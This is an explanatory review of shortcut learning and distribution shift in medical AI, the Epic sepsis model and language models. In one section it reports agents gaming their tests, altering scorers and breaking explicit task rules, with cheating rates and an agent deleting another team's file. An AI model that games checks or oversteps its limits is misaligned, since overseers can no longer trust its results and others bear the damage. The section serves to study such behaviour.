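When spurious correlation or class imbalance was the main problem, standard training had evidently produced usable features, but the classifier weighted them badly. Retraining only the final layer with one method raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. On Living17, where the test images show kinds of animals missing from the training data, the same method scored 26.3%, compared with 27.7% for standard training.

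Evidence like this could show that the shifts are distinct types. However, three of the four datasets with a spurious correlation also had class imbalance, and methods that lack attribute information balance the classes instead. The fourth, a set of cat and dog images called MetaShift, had only a spurious correlation, and the three methods that retrain the classifier changed worst-group accuracy on it by between −0.7 and +3.0 points. Some of the gain credited to correcting spurious correlations may therefore come from correcting class imbalance.

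A later method, from *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), uses a small set of examples with known groups and gives the rare groups extra weight. It achieved the best results at the time on three standard benchmarks, but these covered only the first three shifts.

Even a good repair can fail if developers choose the wrong version of a model. Yang and colleagues report that, on six datasets, choosing the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best available version. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class reduced the gap to 1.8 points and required no knowledge of the groups. They also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which in a diagnostic model means that a larger share of its alarms are false.

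### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana X-rays only for testing. The table gives the AUC for pneumonia.

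| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources did better in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.815, than at either of its own hospitals tested separately. Its AUC was higher, at 0.931, only when the test combined patients from those two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so ranking the combined patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

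That rule was easy to learn from the X-rays. A network trained to identify an X-ray's source was right for 99.95% of those from NIH and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH X-ray were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so the token was not essential.

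Zech and colleagues then changed the link between hospital and disease directly. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, in which 5% had pneumonia overall. When both sources had a rate of 5%, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those sources and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai (a rate of 9.9%, against 0.1% at NIH), the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the same sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from NIH instead, the AUCs were 0.849 and 0.683.

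This experiment is strong evidence that the link inflated the score at the hospitals used for training. The evidence that it lowered the score elsewhere is weaker, because Indiana contributed only 39 X-rays with pneumonia and the 95% confidence intervals for its scores of 0.732 and 0.641 overlap.

The study also contains the other two shifts. Zech and colleagues set the alarm threshold separately at each site to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, 49.1% of the alarms from the network trained on both sources were correct at Mount Sinai, compared with 1.5% at NIH. Specificity was also lower at NIH (23.4%) than at Mount Sinai (45.1%). But even with Mount Sinai's specificity, only about 2.1% of the NIH alarms would have been correct, so the rarity of pneumonia at NIH explains nearly all of the gap in correct alarms. Part of that rarity came from a difference in definition,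 because the Mount Sinai labels counted an X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

The problem remains even when a model is trained and used in a single hospital. A network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error on 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

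Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Many were trained on positive X-rays from one collection and negative X-rays from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated this setup with 408 positive X-rays, taken mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The resulting models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Models trained on the Spanish X-rays also did badly on the first, combined dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

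DeGrave and colleagues tested whether concept shift could explain the drop in performance. The published pictures probably showed visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person can have clear lungs. The researchers relabelled the Spanish X-rays, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the network's complexity did not explain it either.

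Relabelling does not rule out an ordinary covariate shift, such as unfamiliar image quality. Swapping the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray gave more direct evidence of a shortcut, because it changed the model's output much more than swapping random patches of the same size. This shows that the model used the markers, but not how much of the overall loss they caused.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as those used in training. A model that used either cue as a shortcut could therefore pass a test at a new hospital.

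### Removing the medical evidence

Another way to look for shortcuts is to remove the part of the input that doctors use and see whether a model can still find the answer. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (*Mask of Truth*, 2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection. They trained networks on whole images, images without the lungs, and images of the lungs alone.

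Networks trained and tested on X-rays with a black rectangle over the lungs still reached an AUC of at least 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.60. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without the lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

Some of this performance may be legitimate, because an enlarged heart is visible outside the lungs and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the mask. The large black areas also differ from the whole pictures the network was trained on, which may affect its scores.

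The same procedure gave a different result for glaucoma, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from the optic disc at the back of the eye. Networks reached an AUC of 0.78 on the disc alone, 0.58 without it, and 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, with a rectangle over it. These scores are roughly what one would expect from a model that uses the right evidence. But the disc-only network was also sensitive to the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area in only one of the two classes, the AUC could reach 1.0.

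In *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024) proposed a check that, unlike masking, does not require anyone to know where the medical evidence is. They shuffled the pixels of each picture, the time points of each heart recording, and the words and letters of each clinical note. Shuffling destroys shapes and meanings but keeps overall properties such as the balance of dark and bright pixels, which often depend on the equipment. A model trained on shuffled data should do no better than chance unless such properties predict the label.

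Across 13 datasets from 207,487 patients, the shuffled models reached an average AUC of 0.73. Ordinary models averaged 0.87 on data from their own source and 0.68 on data from elsewhere. Ong Ly and colleagues used the shuffled score to predict the score at a new site:

expected AUC = AUC at the original site − AUC on shuffled data + 0.5.

For a model trained on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays, the original score was 0.85 and the shuffled score was 0.63. The formula predicted a score of 0.72 on CheXpert, and the model scored 0.73. On average, the predictions were 0.04 too low. The largest miss was for heart recordings, where the formula predicted 0.52 and the model scored 0.70.

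Subtracting the shuffled score assumes that the ordinary model relies on those overall properties as much as the shuffled model does, and that none of them would help at another hospital. The second assumption held fairly well, since the shuffled models averaged only 0.52 on shuffled data from elsewhere. The first is doubtful because a model trained on shuffled data can learn only from those properties, so its score measures how much of a shortcut is available, not how much of it an ordinary model uses.

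Adding data from a second hospital did not reliably help. The model trained only on MIMIC-CXR scored 0.73 on CheXpert, but one trained on both MIMIC-CXR and the NIH X-rays scored 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the network may first identify an X-ray's source and then apply the shortcut that works for that source, similar to what happened in the pneumonia study.

### A sepsis alert in daily use

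Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, sells a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version after its release in 2018. In independent tests, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

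The second version, released in 2022, is adjusted to each hospital's past data before use. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed it through 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The table's last two columns are for an alarm threshold set in each health system to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Healthy patients with a false alarm | Share of alarms correct |
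|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 4% | 20% |

If the sites differed only in how common sepsis was, the AUC would be the same everywhere and the share of correct alarms would be highest where sepsis was most common. But Michigan had more than twice MetroHealth's rate of sepsis and a smaller share of correct alarms.

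Differences between the hospitals' patients are a more likely explanation. The median stay was about five hours at MetroHealth and almost a day at Michigan, and a model can easily give low scores to people with minor complaints. The typical Michigan patient also received 93 scores, against 11 at MetroHealth, and each score was another chance of a false alarm. These differences are not the whole explanation, because Michigan still had the lowest AUC (0.75, compared with 0.86 at MetroHealth) when Wong and colleagues judged each score separately by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

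Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found the same effect within one health system in Massachusetts. The second version's AUC was 0.95 among emergency patients whom nurses had classed as less urgent and 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. The AUC could therefore fall at a hospital that began to admit sicker patients, even if the model and the signs of sepsis stayed the same.

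They mainly wanted to isolate a change in the label, so they evaluated the same model on the same 198,494 visits under three accepted definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reports, 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance, and 0.89 under the one common in research, which the hospitals had used to train the model. The patients and the model's scores were identical, yet the AUC varied by 0.09, almost as much as the 0.10 difference between Michigan and MetroHealth. Readers who compare studies that use different definitions can therefore mistake concept shift for a better or worse model.

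A model may also use doctors' actions as a shortcut. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection. To test whether the second version only flagged patients whose doctors already suspected an infection, Wong and colleagues counted a prediction as early only if it came before the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test. The AUC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

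The first version of Epic's model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across four sites, and the second version did better at each. Local adjustment may have helped, but Epic also changed the type of model and its inputs, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### How much do models usually lose?

Large losses are common but far from universal. In Ong Ly and colleagues' study, a COVID-19 model fell from 0.99 to 0.64, but a model trained on CheXpert fell only from 0.79 to 0.77 and 0.76 on two outside collections. The shuffling check had predicted 0.72 for both, which would have understated this model's dependability. In two of Zech and colleagues' five comparisons, the loss at the outside hospital was not statistically significant. These were the two tests at Indiana of networks trained at a single site, and the small number of pneumonia cases there could have hidden a moderate loss.

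Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed studies from 2022 to 2025 that tested a model on data from both its original source and elsewhere. The median fall in AUC was only about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, in which 81% did worse on outside data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

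The newer figure is based on only six studies. Suleman and colleagues excluded 211 records at the first stage because they included no outside test, and developers who run such a test may be more careful than those who do not. Some of the six studies also used methods to prepare models for new conditions. In one, a model for finding multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans had an AUC on outside scans of 0.933 when artificial lesions were added to its training data and 0.836 when they were not.

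A small change in AUC can also hide a large change in practice, because AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, not how it performs at a particular alarm threshold. In one of the six studies, a model that detects broken necks kept its sensitivity on older patients (86%, compared with 85% before), but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Similarly, the sepsis alert score that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold.

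## Do large language models still take shortcuts?

Language models were taking shortcuts before chatbots became common. In natural language inference, a standard test of understanding, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen suspected that models answered "follows" whenever the hypothesis reused the premise's words. In 2019 they published HANS, a test that includes many pairs on which this rule fails, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Models that scored well on ordinary test data, drawn from the same distribution as their training data, got most of those pairs wrong. The ordinary data did not reveal the problem because a hypothesis that reused the premise's words usually did follow from it.

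Results are harder to interpret for large language models. Their training text covers much of the web and may include the test questions, so a right answer can come from memory, understanding or a shortcut. A wrong answer may only mean that the model cannot do the task.

### Inference questions without nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from inference questions and measured how often language models still gave the right answer. They compared two collections. The people who wrote MNLI's hypotheses left habits in them, such as using "not" or "never" in contradictions. ANLI's writers had to fool strong models, so fewer of these cues remain. For each model and collection, the researchers calculated

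share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance).

Chance is 33.3% because there are three possible answers. OLMo 3 32B, an open model, normally scored 89.3% on MNLI. Without nouns, it kept 70% of its margin over chance, for an accuracy of about 72%. On ANLI it kept only 19%, and its accuracy fell from 61.6% to about 39%. Every system that answered directly showed the same contrast, keeping 36–72% of its margin on MNLI and 14–29% on ANLI. A version of OLMo with less than a quarter as many parameters kept almost as much on MNLI (68%).

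Memorization does not seem to explain this, even though MNLI is old and widely copied. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training text of OLMo's previous version and found the premises of 72% of the questions in ANLI's first round, but only 21% of those in MNLI. If familiar text helped, the models should have kept more of their accuracy on ANLI than on MNLI, but they did not. Questions with premises in the training text also lost about as much accuracy as the others. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four.

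The researchers also tested questions that no model could have seen. They took sentences that appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses, either in MNLI's style or without its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style questions (50–75%) than on those without the cues (37–57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, which removes words like "not", all seven models that took this version kept less on the MNLI-style questions (42–59%) than on the others (62–74%). Neither memory nor plain inability can explain this pattern, since the questions were new and the models scored 93–98% on the complete questions without the cues.

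The experiment shows that the models can use the cues, but not that they rely on them when a sentence is complete. Deleting the nouns removes much of the proper evidence, and a model that normally uses the whole sentence might rely on "not" only when little else is left. In HANS, the cue conflicts with the right answer, so the results show which one a model follows. The dispute over texture in image classifiers also involved this difference between putting two cues in conflict and removing one. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore conclude that a high MNLI score does not distinguish a model that uses cues from one that draws the inference.

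Knowledge from training can also keep a model accurate when the evidence is removed. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, six models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions without any evidence passages. The wording of the questions did not give away the answers, so the models probably relied on knowledge of biology.

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This might mean that reasoning reduces the use of shortcuts, but the comparison covered only 400 questions per task. The researchers also could not correct Grok's scores for a tendency to favour one answer. The same correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share on MNLI from 22% to 49%. Like the other models, Grok 4.7 kept more on the new questions with the cues (50%) than without them (42%).

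### Unstated constraints

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be there, but most models recommended walking. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Model Says Walk* that only five of 53 models answered correctly every time in a follow-up test. They wanted to know whether the models that said "drive" had taken the car into account, since a model that always recommends driving would also be right.

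They first examined seven open models, whose preference between the two answers they could measure exactly. They varied the distance to the car wash across 14 values from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same for a coffee shop. All seven models' preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, and the curves had similar shapes for both destinations. The need for the car only shifted the curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, whereas a model that treats that need as decisive should prefer driving to the car wash at every distance.

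At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B favoured walking to the coffee shop by about 4,400 to 1 and still favoured walking to the car wash by about 130 to 1, although the right answer there was to drive. GPT-OSS-120B correctly favoured driving to the car wash, by about 8 to 1. But it favoured walking to the coffee shop by only 2.5 to 1, so even a small shift was enough to change its answer. Distance still influenced its decision in the same way.

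To test models more widely, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a small edit. In one pair, changing the item to be moved from a couch to a lamp reverses the sensible choice. Human raters confirmed the preferred action in both versions. The table shows how often models and raters chose the action that the constraint calls for, such as driving, when the constraint applied and when it did not. Selectivity is the difference between these two rates, calculated from unrounded figures. A model that always drives would score 0, and a perfect model would score 1.

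| | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first among the ten models tested on scenarios where the constraint applied, but fourth on selectivity because it also acted on constraints that were absent. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the same ratings were used to select the test scenarios.

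Pairing also guards against memorized answers, since a model that had simply learned "drive" from the viral question would probably give the same answer after the edit. To test whether the models failed because they lacked knowledge, the researchers added a clause stating the missing fact, for example that the couch was too heavy to carry. This raised Llama 4 Scout's rate of correct choices by 16 percentage points compared with an irrelevant clause of similar length, so in some scenarios the model could use the fact but had not supplied it on its own. Seven of the ten models gained at most seven points, though most of those seven had little room to improve.

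These results fit a shortcut from "near" to "walk", but nobody has traced the preference to a particular link in the training text. The models also make two opposite errors, ignoring the constraint and applying it where it is absent. Llama 4 Scout usually made the first error in 19 scenarios and usually made the second in 39, while Claude Opus 4.6 made only the second, in 19 scenarios. A single error rate would combine the two, although fixing one can make the other worse.

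An instruction can raise a model's overall score while lowering its score on prompts where a constraint applies. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions for success before answering raised the share of prompts it answered correctly all ten times from 51.2% to 57.8%. But the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0% on prompts where a constraint applied, so the overall gain came from prompts without one. Li and colleagues also tried three such instructions on four models using the validated pairs, and only one of the 12 combinations produced a statistically reliable improvement, of 0.04 in selectivity.

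The ten models did worst in cases like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination. They chose correctly in 73% of these trials when the constraint applied, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of constraint. The models date from July 2026 or earlier and do not include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may no longer fail in this way.

### Shortcuts planted in training

Researchers can establish where a shortcut comes from by deliberately putting it into the training data. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. One network was given the full record of the calculation, while another with the same architecture was given only the part it was currently solving.

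The researchers built six sets of training data in which some feature of the full record always matched the answer. In one, a value from deep inside the calculation equaled the final result. They then tested the networks on expressions where the feature no longer matched the answer. The network with the full record had scored at least 99.7% on data like its training data, but its accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7% on these expressions. The network with the restricted view scored between 86.0% and 99.7% on them.

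The wrong answers are the best evidence of a shortcut. In the example with the copied value, the network gave that value in 92.7% of the new cases. If it had simply been unable to do the arithmetic, its errors would have varied more. Its high score before the change does not prove that it could do the arithmetic, because copying would have earned the same score. But in a separate experiment without a planted cue, a network with the full record solved new expressions almost perfectly after enough training, which it could not have done by memorizing particular answers.

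These networks had six layers and the cue was perfectly reliable, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can operate in a language model, but not how often it does in commercial ones. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) came closer to current practice by using reinforcement learning to train existing models with 3 and 4 billion parameters. This method makes a model's outputs more likely when a check approves them. In one version, each maths question's answer was the same as its question number. In another, the check accepted any answer divisible by five.

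The models learned to exploit both flaws and earned more reward than a model trained without them. When the researchers removed the hint from the question numbers or made it misleading, the 3-billion-parameter model did worse than one trained on clean questions. It had evidently learned to use the hint in place of some of what it should have learned, much as an image classifier can fail to learn a harder feature when an easy one is available.

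Zhang and colleagues counted an individual answer as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. This rule excludes questions the model could solve anyway, but it cannot show whether the model used the hint instead of solving the problem or because it could not solve it. Their rule for the faulty check is even looser, because it counts any wrong answer that the check accepts. A wrong answer can pass by chance, since about one in five whole numbers is divisible by five.

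The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to whether they had used a shortcut. GPT-4o tried to detect shortcuts by reading the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions to programming questions that contained hidden answers. Its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 0.38. A method based on how early the model became confident in its final answer scored 0.75, but a model may also settle on an answer early because the question is easy for it.

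The simplicity bias that leads models to take shortcuts can also favour the intended method. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic with one written intermediate step and corrupted that step in some of the examples. With little corruption, the networks calculated the answer from the written step. Above a certain level of corruption, they ignored the step and calculated the answer directly from the question. Wang and colleagues attribute the first result to simplicity bias, because using the written step requires one operation and skipping it requires two.

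### Agents that game their tests

An agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files or running programs. Some agents engage in reward hacking, which Efroni (2026) defines in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* as meeting a task's checks while violating its purpose. For example, an agent might alter a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

The security company Gray Swan measures how often models cheat in 25 scenarios. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Current models therefore still cheat, but at very different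 rates. Even among Google models released within a week of each other in November 2026, Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, in 18.6% of runs.

Measured rates of cheating apply only to the tasks tested. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with opportunities to skip checks or tamper with the scoring, and exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. MIRI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, reports in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to cheat in about 80% of runs on an early version of another benchmark.

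There is a good case for calling reward hacking a form of shortcut learning. The US standards agency NIST describes it as reinforcement learning settling on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. If a check accepts both honest work and a trick, both earn the same score, just as the stars-and-moons network could score equally well by using shape or position. Geirhos and colleagues included the program that paused Tetris among their examples of shortcuts for this reason. The whole process, from the flaw in the reward to the behaviour it produced, can be seen in the models that Zhang and colleagues trained with a faulty check.

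But an agent may have information about the intended task, such as an explicit rule, that the stars-and-moons image network lacked. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for attempts in cybersecurity tests to act outside the task's scope or break an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which made such an attempt in 67 of 475 runs. AISI used another language model to find the cases and treats its figures as minimum estimates. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning included concerns about prohibited actions that it then carried out.

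Cheating also depends on what agents see other agents do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

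The behaviour carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a different problem with no examples in view, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* similarly reports that fine-tuning a model to cheat on tasks with minor consequences greatly increased cheating on more serious ones. A shortcut tied to one cue, such as a coloured pixel, should stop working when the cue is gone, so these agents had learned something more general, perhaps a tendency to aim for whatever passes the check.

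The label "cheating" also covers several kinds of behaviour. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists three that Gray Swan counts: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. That could be carelessness about side effects rather than an attempt to fool a check, and a more secure scoring program would not prevent it.

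Gaming a test and taking a shortcut are most alike in how training can produce them. There is less evidence that they work alike after training, or that one repair would fix both. One reason for doubt is that Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs but showed the smallest gap between MNLI and ANLI when Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns. This is only one model, but it shows that a small gap between those benchmarks does not guarantee a low rate of cheating.

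## Do a model's errors gather in identifiable groups of inputs?

Researchers found most of the failures described so far because they already suspected a particular cue, such as the scenery behind an animal or the marks that identify a hospital. Models can also fail on groups of inputs that nobody has thought to check, so researchers use programs that search a model's results for groups where errors are unusually common.

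### Hidden stratification

Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several kinds of input and a good average score hides the model's failure on one of them. Suppose 1,000 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and in 900 of them the patient already has a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. A model that detects 98% of those 900 cases and 50% of the other 100 detects 932 in total. Its sensitivity is 93%, but it misses half of the patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis.

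Worst-group accuracy would reveal the problem, but only if someone had recorded which X-rays show a drain. Average accuracy barely reflects errors in a small group, because those errors lower it by the group's share of the data multiplied by its error rate. A model can fail on every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that skin-lesion classifiers do noticeably worse on darker skin, which is rare in their training data. Measuring that gap requires a dataset that records skin tone.

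### How slice discovery works

Slice discovery methods look for slices with high error rates when nobody has labelled the groups. A typical search has four steps.

1. Represent each input as a vector, which is a list of numbers, so that similar inputs have similar numbers. The numbers usually come from inside a neural network.
2. Group the inputs by similarity and error, so that each group contains inputs that look alike and go wrong in the same way.
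3. Describe each group in words.
4. Confirm the description on fresh data, by collecting new inputs that fit it and checking that the model does worse on them.

*Domino* (2022) introduced an early method of this kind. It represents pictures with CLIP, a network that gives similar vectors to a picture and a matching caption. The method groups pictures that have similar vectors and similar mistakes, then looks for phrases whose vectors are close to the group's. Because CLIP is separate from the model under test, a phrase may describe what the pictures have in common without describing what made the model fail. Domino's explanation for one group of misclassified portraits of women was "man".

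CB-SLICE avoids this problem by analysing a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first estimates whether an input has each of a list of named properties, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then works out the label from those estimates. CB-SLICE begins by selecting the concepts that most influence the wrong answers. If c is the model's estimate of the probability that a concept is present, the concept's influence on one answer is

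(1 − c) × D₀ + c × D₁,

where D₀ and D₁ measure how far the model's answer moves when the program sets the concept to "absent" or "present". CB-SLICE then represents each misclassified input by its scores on the selected concepts. It groups inputs with similar scores, favouring groups whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. To describe a group, it changes one concept at a time and lists those that most affect which inputs belong to it.

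These descriptions refer to something the model used to reach its answer. But the method works only on models of this kind, and it cannot identify a cause that is missing from the list of concepts.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the descriptions instead. It analyses object detectors, which locate and name each object in a picture. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, some from a description of the task and some from captions of sample pictures. A second model, which takes both pictures and text, scores how well each object fits each condition, from 0 to 1. GH-ESD keeps a condition if errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept dumpsters that look like trucks, but rejected very distant cars because their error rate showed no consistent trend.

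### Benchmarks with known slices

To score a slice-finding method, researchers need to know which slices it should find, so they often plant them in the data. For example, Konforti and colleagues planted two in MNIST-Sum, where a model adds two handwritten digits. They coloured 90% of the pairs of ones red, which makes the uncoloured pairs of ones hard, and made pairs of twos rare.

The usual score is Precision@10. A method ranks inputs by how typical they are of a group, and the score is the share of the top ten that belong to the known slice. Only the best-matching group counts for each known slice. The table shows the results Konforti and colleagues report for one version of their concept bottleneck model. K-means is a standard clustering algorithm that ignores the model's errors.

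| Dataset | Known slices | K-means | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| MetaShift | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| MNIST-Sum | Uncoloured pairs of ones, pairs of twos | 0.08 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

The low scores for K-means suggest that similarity alone is not enough to find these slices. But the comparison favours CB-SLICE, which groups only misclassified inputs, whereas Domino also groups correctly classified ones. Models fail unusually often on the known slices, so even a random sample of errors would contain many inputs from those slices. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that working only with errors probably explains the advantage, but their comparison does not include such a sample.

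Scores also depend on the setup. On Waterbirds, Konforti and colleagues obtained between 0.53 and 0.72 for Domino, depending on the model they analysed. Zhang and colleagues report a perfect 1.00 on the same dataset for both Domino and GH-ESD.

Zhang and colleagues also built a harder benchmark from real errors. They ran four object detectors and one model that outlines objects on more than 12,000 pictures. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, half of them for object detection. GH-ESD scored 0.73 on the detection slices, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best earlier method they tested. GH-ESD scored 0.62 using only the conditions proposed from the task description and 0.21 using only those drawn from captions. Most of its success therefore came from general knowledge of what makes objects hard to detect, such as another object in front of them.

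This benchmark cannot measure what share of a detector's errors fall into slices, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the defined slices with the right answer.

### Groups that arise by chance

Clustering programs can return clusters from any data. K-means, for example, divides even random noise into as many groups as the user requests, and some of those groups will contain more errors than others.

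Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs and its errors have nothing to do with what the inputs contain. An analyst divides the inputs at random into 200 groups of 50. The average group has five errors. The chance that a particular group has at least ten, an error rate of 20% or more, follows from the binomial distribution:

P(10 or more errors) = 1 − Σ C(50, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9⁵⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.0245,

where the sum runs from k = 0 to k = 9 and C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs from 50. Among 200 groups, about five (200 × 0.0245 = 4.9) will have an error rate of at least 20%. An analyst who looked only at those five could probably find something that the inputs in each had in common, and would then have five plausible failure patterns that do not exist. Larger groups make such accidents much rarer. With 200 inputs in a group, the chance of an error rate of 20% or more is about 1 in 59,000.

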